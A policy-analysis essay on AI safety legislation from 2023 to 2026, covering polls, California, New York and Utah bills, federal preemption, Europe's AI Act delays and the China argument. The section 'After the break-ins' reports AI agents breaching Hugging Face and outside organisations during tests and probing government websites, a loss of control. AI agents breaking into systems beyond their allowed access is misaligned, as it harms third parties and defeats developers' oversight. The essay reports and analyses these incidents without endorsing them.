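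They thought the most promising measures were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. They ranked mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors last. They also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. RAND, which published the study, suggested that progress might depend on states and on voluntary action by industry.

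Events have mostly matched this forecast so far. California passed SB 53 later in 2025, the technology companies' accord with Trump is voluntary, and as of December 2026 Congress had not agreed on a federal law. But the forecast runs until at least 2030, so two years without a law are weak evidence for it.

The experts' pessimism about mandatory audits now looks less justified. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that she was more optimistic about federal regulation than a year earlier because the public was more engaged and several states had passed laws. The experts also gave their ratings more than a year before OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, and one serious incident can make a forecast of what Congress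 will do outdated.

The panel's experts may have rated audits low because they doubted that audits would reduce the risk, that Congress would require them, or both, so the rating doesn't show what they thought of the economic arguments for audits. The panel had only 24 participants, so its ratings also depend heavily on whom RAND invited.

### What voters have told pollsters

Polls show that many Americans are uneasy about AI, but the wording of each question limits what we can conclude from the answers. In a September 2026 poll by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, 64% of Americans said that AI had been developing "too fast". That answer is about speed, and someone who gave it could want an outside audit, a ban on new data centres, or no new law at all.

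The Institute for Family Studies' *The artificial politics of artificial intelligence* reports that 36% of US voters chose "a big threat" when asked which of four descriptions came closest to their view of AI. Another 35% chose "concerning", 21% "intriguing" and 8% "exciting". These answers do not show what people feel threatened by, which could be anything from losing a job to human extinction.

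Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll from the November 2026 congressional elections in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote. The question combined two issues. Voters angry about a data centre's effect on their electricity bills, voters who wanted a data centre for the jobs, and voters who feared losing control of AI would all give the same answer. The poll is good evidence that the subject mattered in the election, but it cannot show how many people voted for safety requirements.

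Some pollsters ask people to choose between competing goals. In an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters, reported by Swartz in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a majority preferred stricter regulation even when the question suggested that the United States might lose its lead over China as a result. This is a useful test of the most common strategic argument against regulation. But losing a national lead is a remote concern for most people, and they may not believe it would happen.

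The AI Policy Institute, which advocates safety rules, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority*, found that they preferred required safeguards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%, but preferred a temporary ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. An advocate could cite the second result as strong public support for a ban, although most voters would apparently prefer something milder.

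None of these questions included a cost to respondents, and climate polls show that support can fall sharply as the cost rises. In November 2018, the AP-NORC Center and the University of Chicago's energy institute found that 57% of Americans would accept a $1 monthly charge on their electricity bill to fight climate change, but only 23% would accept $40. Pollsters could similarly ask whether people would support compulsory AI testing if it raised the price of a chatbot by $5 a month or delayed each new model by six months. Many safety requirements would probably cost users less than that, so support might hold up well, but the existing polls cannot show whether it would.

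### Whether an economic frame can backfire

Economic arguments encourage people to consider whether a policy is worth the money. Common Cause Foundation's *Is reframing climate change a waste of time?* argues that this can weaken support for things people now regard as a shared good. Its example is Britain's National Health Service. Most people do not ask whether they get as much out of it as they put in, and the foundation thinks that encouraging them to do so would be corrosive. Economic arguments may have the same effect on support for safety rules. Few passengers ask whether aircraft inspections are worth the money, but they might start to if airlines kept telling them that inspections pay for themselves.

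This argument is plausible, but it is not experimental evidence. Bernauer and McGrath's negative estimates among people who did not take climate change seriously are consistent with it, but they were not statistically significant and could be due to chance.

The more immediate danger is that an advocate who says a rule will help the economy gives opponents a reason to publish their own figures. The objections to such a figure can be harder to explain than the figure itself, as with the €31 billion estimate for the EU's AI Act.

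McCright and colleagues tested messages that framed climate action as an economic opportunity, a matter of national security, a religious duty or a benefit to public health, with or without a message denying climate change. The four frames had little or no effect on what people believed. The denial message reduced belief in climate change and support for cutting emissions, and its effect on beliefs was larger among conservatives. Advocates who test a frame without an opposing message may therefore overestimate its effect.

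The denial message attacked climate science, not the cost of climate policy, so this experiment does not show that an economic frame provokes a damaging dispute about money. To test that, researchers could give people either a safety argument or an economic argument for the same AI rule, then show half of each group an estimate of its compliance cost. If the estimate reduced support more among those who read the economic argument, the frame would have made the rule easier to attack. Bernauer and McGrath similarly call for experiments that test frames against counter-frames.

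Praising AI's economic promise could also weaken support for regulating it. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, the optimistic statement slightly reduced demand for government intervention. That statement promised to promote AI rather than make it safer, but a speech that spends ten minutes on AI-driven growth and one minute on audits might leave a similar impression.

Framing can also affect party politics. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators for *How New Issues Become Polarized* and identified competing definitions of the problem as one trigger of partisan division over AI. If legislators see AI safety as a dispute about business regulation, they may fall back on their parties' usual positions. Schiff and Schiff found no partisan difference in 2021, but they measured interest in a webinar, at a time when few legislators had had to vote on AI.

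Even a harmless frame takes up time and attention, so Bernauer and McGrath advise governments to keep climate risk as the main justification for climate policy unless another works better. The same advice seems reasonable for speeches about AI to the general public, since many people already worry about AI and tend to put safety ahead of innovation. Economic arguments are more relevant to officials who already accept the danger but fear the expense. A credible estimate that an audit would cost a large developer a fraction of a percent of its revenue would address their concern, although researchers have yet to show that such estimates change officials' minds.

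## The record of AI legislation and summits, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, lawmakers heard economic arguments for and against almost every AI safety proposal, so the best way to test whether those arguments affected outcomes is to compare similar decisions. If a governor cites the same economic facts when rejecting one bill and signing another, those facts cannot explain why the outcomes differed.

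### California's two bills

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers of advanced models to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could hold them liable for harm. Developers would also have had to be able to turn their models off. The bill would also have imposed duties on companies that supply computing power for training and created a state Board of Frontier Models.

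Opponents argued that the bill would damage California's economy. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, said it would have stifled AI innovation and put California's place as the global hub of innovation at "tremendous risk". Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later admitted to mixed feelings. He said in KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* that precise tests would have been too rigid and would soon have been outdated.

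Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) pointed out that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warned against curtailing innovation. He also objected that the bill covered only the largest models. He wrote that smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security.

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) repeats the figure of 32 companies out of 50, this time to praise a law that it says will build public trust and spur innovation. It adds that Bay Area companies received more than half of the world's venture funding for AI start-ups in 2024. These figures describe the industry before the law took effect, so they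 do not show that the law helps growth. Since Newsom used the same statistic both times, the industry's importance to California cannot explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other.

Governor Newsom's objection to size thresholds cannot explain why he vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53, because SB 53 also applies only to the largest models. The bills differ much more in the duties they impose. SB 53 leaves out SB 1047's shutdown requirement, liability for harm, new board and duties on computing suppliers. It requires safety plans and incident reports, protects whistleblowers and lets the attorney general seek fines from companies that break its rules. A developer can meet most of these duties without changing when it releases a model.

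After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill. The group found that evidence of AI's contribution to weapons risks and loss of control had grown even in the months before its final report, according to a California State Senate press release. Newsom may therefore have signed SB 53 because it was cheaper, because the danger looked greater, or because he trusted the advice he had commissioned.

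Supporters of SB 53 relied heavily on the level-playing-field argument. The press release says the bill turns voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law. Anthropic endorsed it, arguing that developers might otherwise cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. American exporters made the same argument about foreign bribery.

Other companies fought SB 53. OODA Loop's *Anthropic endorses California’s AI safety bill, SB 53* reports that the trade groups CTA and Chamber of Progress lobbied against it. Government Technology's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* reports that some of the industry's largest companies spent millions on a last-minute campaign. The bill became law anyway, so industry opposition does not always stop a bill.

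### New York, Illinois and Utah

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it, but only after its sponsors accepted a rewrite. City & State New York (2025) reports that her opening proposal copied California's SB 53 almost word for word and that legislators won a few stronger provisions. According to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025), the law gives developers 72 hours to report threatening incidents, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and creates an oversight office to which developers must pay a fee.

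The sponsors presented the Act as good for both safety and growth. Their announcement, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), says the Act passed despite millions of dollars in lobbying by large technology companies. A month before the signing, Leading the Future, a political group funded by technology investors and executives, chose as its first target Alex Bores, one of the sponsors, who was running for Congress.

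After Hochul aligned the bill with California's, part of the industry welcomed it. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents New York technology companies, called the alignment a step towards reducing "patchwork policy". The cost of complying with many state laws depends mostly on how much they differ. To take invented figures, suppose a developer spends $20 million a year on one state's safety plan and reports. If all fifty states had the same law and each extra filing cost $100,000, the total would be about $25 million. If each state required entirely different work, the total could reach $1 billion. Copying another state's law can therefore address much of the industry's complaint without any action by Congress.

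Illinois's SB 315 is another of these state measures. In June 2026 the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, listed frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois among those that a federal bill would replace, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). At that point the patchwork facing frontier developers was made up of laws in three states, two of which closely matched.

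Utah's HB 286, by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, was also similar to SB 53, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue and a requirement that large developers publish safety plans. It went further on children by requiring a protection plan for popular chatbots, and it gave whistleblowers a right to sue. A House committee approved it without dissent. On February 12, 2026, the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill then died in the Senate.

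| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | HB 286 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | California | California | New York | Utah |
| Safety plan | Yes, sent to attorney general | Yes, published | Yes | Yes, published |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No | No | No |
| Oversight | New board | Existing state offices | New office, with fees | Existing AI office |
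| Result | Vetoed, 2024 | Signed, 2025 | Signed, 2025 | Died in Senate, 2026 |

Dropping the heaviest duties may have helped SB 53 and the RAISE Act pass, but Utah's HB 286 also left them out and failed. It would have cost developers about as much as SB 53, and less if they already complied in California. The White House's opposition explains the bill's failure better than cost does, though Utah's senators may have had other reasons. Despite opposing the White House, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary in June with 69.5% of the vote, though voters may have chosen him for other reasons, such as his earlier law on social media data.

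### The federal fight over state laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on most state AI regulation. OpenAI had told the government that state rules could be burdensome to comply with and could weaken competitiveness and national security. Google had asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models. Supporters in Congress argued that without the ban the United States might lose the AI race to China.

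The Senate removed the ban on state AI laws in July by 99 votes to 1. The House had passed the ban by a single vote, but as a small part of a huge budget bill, whereas senators voted on the ban itself, so the two votes are not directly comparable. Senators of both parties had heard about the cost of fifty different sets of rules and still refused to override state laws without a federal law to replace them.

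In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at limiting state AI laws. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act soon afterwards. Representative Ted Lieu's office responded to the order by saying that only Congress could establish a national framework overriding state laws.

The next attempt combined preemption with federal duties. In June 2026 Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required frontier developers to publish safety plans, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, and would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. Obernolte said the draft would promote innovation and keep the United States in the lead, and Trahan said it would address AI's threats without "smothering American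 innovation". Preemption resembled a side payment, since developers would accept federal duties in return for relief from state ones.

Safety groups thought preemption was too much to concede. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that it would be a "generational mistake", and his group advertised against it in Trahan's home state. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the provision to challenge state laws in court.

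Obernolte and Trahan then introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed overriding only state laws that protect people less than the bill would. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. Her version would offer developers less relief from the patchwork of state laws, because states could still add stricter rules. She proposed it after the state lawmakers' protest and the advertising, but also after an election that gave her party control of the next Congress, so the timing does not show which of these changed her mind.

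### After the break-ins

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, during an internal test of their hacking abilities. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests. OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had also probed US government websites.

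None of the damage came close to $1 billion. A break-even analysis that counted only losses so far would therefore have justified only cheap precautions. The break-ins mattered politically because they showed that developers could lose control of their systems even in tests meant to be safe, a danger many people had considered speculative.

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after the first disclosure. It would fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency shutdown order, but it might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the bill covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, while the breach involved an unreleased model and began during a test.

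Other proposals from both parties would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' developers and operators, according to Crowell & Moring. The Great American AI Act, by contrast, dates from June 4, before the July disclosures, so the break-ins cannot have prompted its safety duties.

Senator Ted Cruz's position seems to have shifted more. In 2025 he held a hearing on winning the AI race and said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style rules. By September 2026 he was negotiating with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a duty to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophes. Stan relays a Reuters report that the negotiators also wanted to override state laws and that the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. If the Hugging Face breach changed Cruz's priorities, it did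 not do so immediately. After the breach, but before the August recess, he cancelled a committee session on AI, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

Few senators expected quick results. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, report that John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was promoting a kill switch that companies would control themselves. He thought a broader AI bill would be "impossible" before the November election.

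The Trump administration preferred voluntary measures. In June it set up voluntary government reviews of new frontier models, and on September 29 Trump signed the accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The Associated Press notes that the accord left room for later regulation but that Trump encouraged "self-policing". A voluntary promise costs the government nothing and does not threaten share prices, but it does little for a company worried about less careful competitors, because nobody can compel them to keep it.

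Anthropic had meanwhile drafted its own federal bill. Baker Botts reports that under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control. The Department of Commerce would be the only federal agency that could seek to suspend a model, and the bill would override some state laws.

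The strictness of this trigger depends on what "foreseeable" means. A 1% chance of losing $1 billion is an expected loss of $10 million, while a month's delay to a major model could postpone hundreds of millions of dollars in sales. A court that weighed only these sums would rarely block a model near the threshold. But a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster is an expected loss of $10 billion, which would outweigh the delayed sales. The draft also protects developers from other agencies and from some state duties, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to want it as well as a safety reason.

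### Money and votes in the 2026 election

Both sides spent heavily on politics. Leading the Future began in 2025 with more than $100 million committed by backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes the group as bipartisan and reports that technology lobbying groups promised more pressure on lawmakers who favoured AI rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports safety rules. After the election, an organisation called Irreplaceable started a campaign of at least $1 million to halt all frontier development.

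Spending shows how much each side thought was at stake, but not what effect the money had. Groups often support candidates who would have won anyway, and a campaign funded by AI companies may be mostly about other subjects. One clear result is that Wiener, the author of both California bills, won a seat in the US House.

Democrats won control of both chambers in November. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats and 173 Republicans in the House, and 56 Democrats and 44 Republicans in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need at least four Republican senators to pass an AI law through the ordinary process. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), a Cato Institute article, uses the prospect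 of a veto to argue for light rules that address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation.

Voters were clearest about data centres, approving more than 40 ballot measures to restrict them. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that includes protections for electricity customers against the cost of serving data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. Electricity costs are immediate and visible to voters, and limiting them apparently won bipartisan support more easily than reducing the risk of catastrophe did.

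Business opinion was divided. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, published a plan for mandatory incident reporting, liability rules and government power to halt dangerous models. In the House, more than two dozen members from both parties joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus.

The election may also make the industry more eager for a single federal rule. Democrats took full control of six more states, and Lau and colleagues expect that states may act faster than Congress. Each new state law that differs from California's would make federal preemption more valuable to developers, who might then accept stricter federal duties to get it. If the new laws copy California's, developers will have less reason to accept those duties.

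### Europe's turn to competitiveness

European governments disagreed over competitiveness before the AI Act was finished. In 2022 France had proposed extending the draft to general-purpose models, but by late 2023 it had joined Germany and Italy in arguing for voluntary self-regulation so that European companies could compete globally. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) connects the change to Mistral, a French developer founded in 2023. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former minister, warned that high compliance costs could "kill Mistral".

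The argument failed in December 2023, when negotiators agreed on a law that kept duties for general-purpose models, with the heaviest on those that pose systemic risk. It had more success in 2025, after Mario Draghi's report on Europe's weak competitiveness. The European Commission withdrew a proposed law on AI liability, and Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in applying the AI Act. In November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which it estimated would save several hundred million euros a year.

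The Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before most rules for high-risk systems were due to apply. The National Law Review reported that those rules will now start in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The amendments also banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, starting December 2, 2026. The duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk stayed in force.

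Europe therefore postponed rules for companies that use AI in sensitive fields but kept its rules for frontier developers. The Commission justified the package by its savings, and concern for competitiveness alone might have led to the same choice, because most frontier developers are American and far more European companies are users of AI. But the Commission had other reasons to delay. The technical standards for high-risk systems were late, which would have made the original deadline difficult to enforce, and the Trump administration was lobbying against the AI Act.

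Companies that had already prepared for the original deadline gained little from the delay, and those that had spent the most on compliance lost some of their advantage over competitors that had waited. Repeated delays can also weaken the argument that rules give businesses predictability, since a company may hesitate to prepare for a deadline that might move again.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

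The first global AI summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, focused on safety. The United States, China and the EU joined a declaration on the risks of frontier models, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that its only firm commitment was to meet again. A second summit, in Seoul in 2024, continued this work. The countries gave up very little at these meetings, so their attention to safety is weak evidence that they would have accepted costly rules.

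The Paris summit in February 2025 promoted investment. US Vice President JD Vance warned there that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. In June the G7 group of rich democracies issued a statement on AI and prosperity that, by Kraus's count, did not contain the word "safety". Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the American institute also dropped "safety" from its name.

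Kraus considers Trump's return to power a major cause of this shift but not the only one, because France had begun planning its summit and questioning European liability rules before the 2024 election. Kraus also points to competition with China, industry lobbying and growing evidence that AI was profitable. These causes are hard to separate, since governments may have become keener on growth because they saw AI companies earning more or because they wanted to please Washington.

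India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. It focused on spreading AI's benefits, including to poorer countries. The head of the American delegation rejected global governance of AI. For a country with few frontier developers, access to cheap AI is a more immediate economic interest than another country's safety rules, even though an accident abroad could harm it.

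President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed on limiting AI's role in nuclear decisions. President Trump resumed talks with China about AI in 2026. Axios reported that on September 25, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the Trump administration announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China calls an AI dialogue. The next exchange was due by November.

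A communication channel costs little and does not slow either country's developers. It is meant to prevent an accident from becoming a conflict, so the argument for it is more about security than economics. The timing, two months after the Hugging Face breach, is consistent with a response to the break-ins, but the two governments were also negotiating over trade and had broader reasons to show progress.

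### The argument about China

Opponents of safety rules often argue that such rules would give China the lead in AI. In 2025 OpenAI warned the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. Even people worried about AI's dangers have used the argument. In 2023 Dario Amodei told Congress that AI posed grave threats to national security, but that an American pause would only hand power to adversaries.

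In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, rejects three assumptions that this argument depends on: that a country that moves faster can keep its lead, that safety rules slow developers appreciably, and that arriving first without safeguards makes the country safer.

On the first, Abiri cites a ranking based on users' preferences, in which the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China and almost twelve times as much private investment. He thinks the gap narrowed anyway because running models became much cheaper, developers released many of them openly, and researchers took their knowledge with them when they changed jobs.

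The figures are old for a field that changes this quickly. In September 2026 the best model on an index by the firm Artificial Analysis scored 58, while Xiaomi, a Chinese company, claimed that its own model scored 46, the highest of any openly available model. More importantly, delay can do harm even when the lead is short. If the United States is only six months ahead, a rule that delays its developers by six months would remove the lead. Abiri's evidence makes the lead seem less valuable, because it will not last, but also easier to lose through delay.

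Abiri shows that China also regulates. Since 2023 it has required security assessments for many public AI services, and Baidu's chatbot waited about six months for approval. Abiri also reports that the final Chinese rules dropped the draft's general licensing requirement, which he attributes partly to a similar reluctance to slow developers. China's behaviour therefore fits both sides of the debate, since it is willing to accept some delay for political control but also takes the race into account.

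Abiri adds that rules can speed companies up. Financial firms in a British programme for testing products under supervision reached the market 40% faster than firms using the usual approval process. This compares two ways of regulating, so it does not show that regulated firms move faster than unregulated ones. The firms that regulators accepted may also have been more promising from the start. Abiri acknowledges that badly designed rules can be expensive, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, an American banking law, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

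Abiri's third point is strongest for dangers that spread. If competitors can copy or steal a model within months, a country that builds one capable of designing pathogens also helps its enemies get one sooner. Safeguards before release then protect the country itself. The point is harder to defend for a model that can improve its successors, because a lead of a few months might then grow instead of disappearing. Abiri answers with examples such as nuclear and chemical weapons, where early rules left compliant countries with lasting advantages. Those technologies could not speed up their own development, so the examples don't settle whether his point holds for a model that can.

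Even if Abiri were wrong on every point, the China argument would be a weak objection to a duty to publish a safety plan. It is a much stronger objection to a long pause that binds only American companies, so advocates of such a pause need to answer it as well as present a favourable cost estimate.

### Which explanation fits best

The economic arguments fit the content of the new laws better than the decisions to pass them. Where binding rules survived, they mostly required inexpensive actions from large companies, and lawmakers removed or postponed several costlier duties. One would expect this pattern if compliance costs mattered, but also if lawmakers lacked the expertise to write strict tests, a concern that Amodei and Newsom both raised in different forms.

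The table compares American decisions by party and by whether they came before the public learned of the break-ins in July 2026.

| Decision | Governor or president | Before or after the disclosures | New legal duties on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Democrat | Before | No |
| SB 53, California | Democrat | Before | Yes |
| RAISE Act, New York | Democrat | Before | Yes |
| Illinois frontier law | Democrat | Before | Yes |
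| HB 286, Utah | Republican | Before | No |
| September accord | Republican | After | No |

All three sets of state duties preceded the disclosures of the break-ins, so the break-ins cannot explain them. They are a much more plausible explanation for the later burst of federal bills, particularly the kill switch proposals and the attempts to let victims sue. By early December, no binding federal law had resulted.

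National security fears supported both regulation and opposition to it. Fear of China supported the attempts to stop state regulation, while fear of biological weapons and cyberattacks supported Anthropic's draft and the Senate talks. Cruz appeared to combine these fears by supporting federal powers over the most dangerous models while opposing state rules.

Voters fit the pattern less well so far. Polls showed public unease about AI well before Congress took safety bills seriously, and the November result is too recent to have led to a law. The ballot measures on data centres are better evidence that voters can change AI policy directly, but those measures concern local costs.

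Party control fits the outcomes in the table most closely, since the new duties all came from states with Democratic governors. With only six decisions, this could easily be a coincidence, and some cases don't fit. Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047, and Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, came to support a federal ban on state AI laws after signing one himself. Utah's Republican House committee approved HB 286 without dissent. The White House's position may matter more than party, because the Utah bill failed after the White House opposed it, and the accord fits its preference for voluntary measures. That position is partly economic, since Trump sees AI as supporting the stock market. An economic argument may therefore have had its greatest influence through one president who already believed it, rather than by persuading legislators in general.
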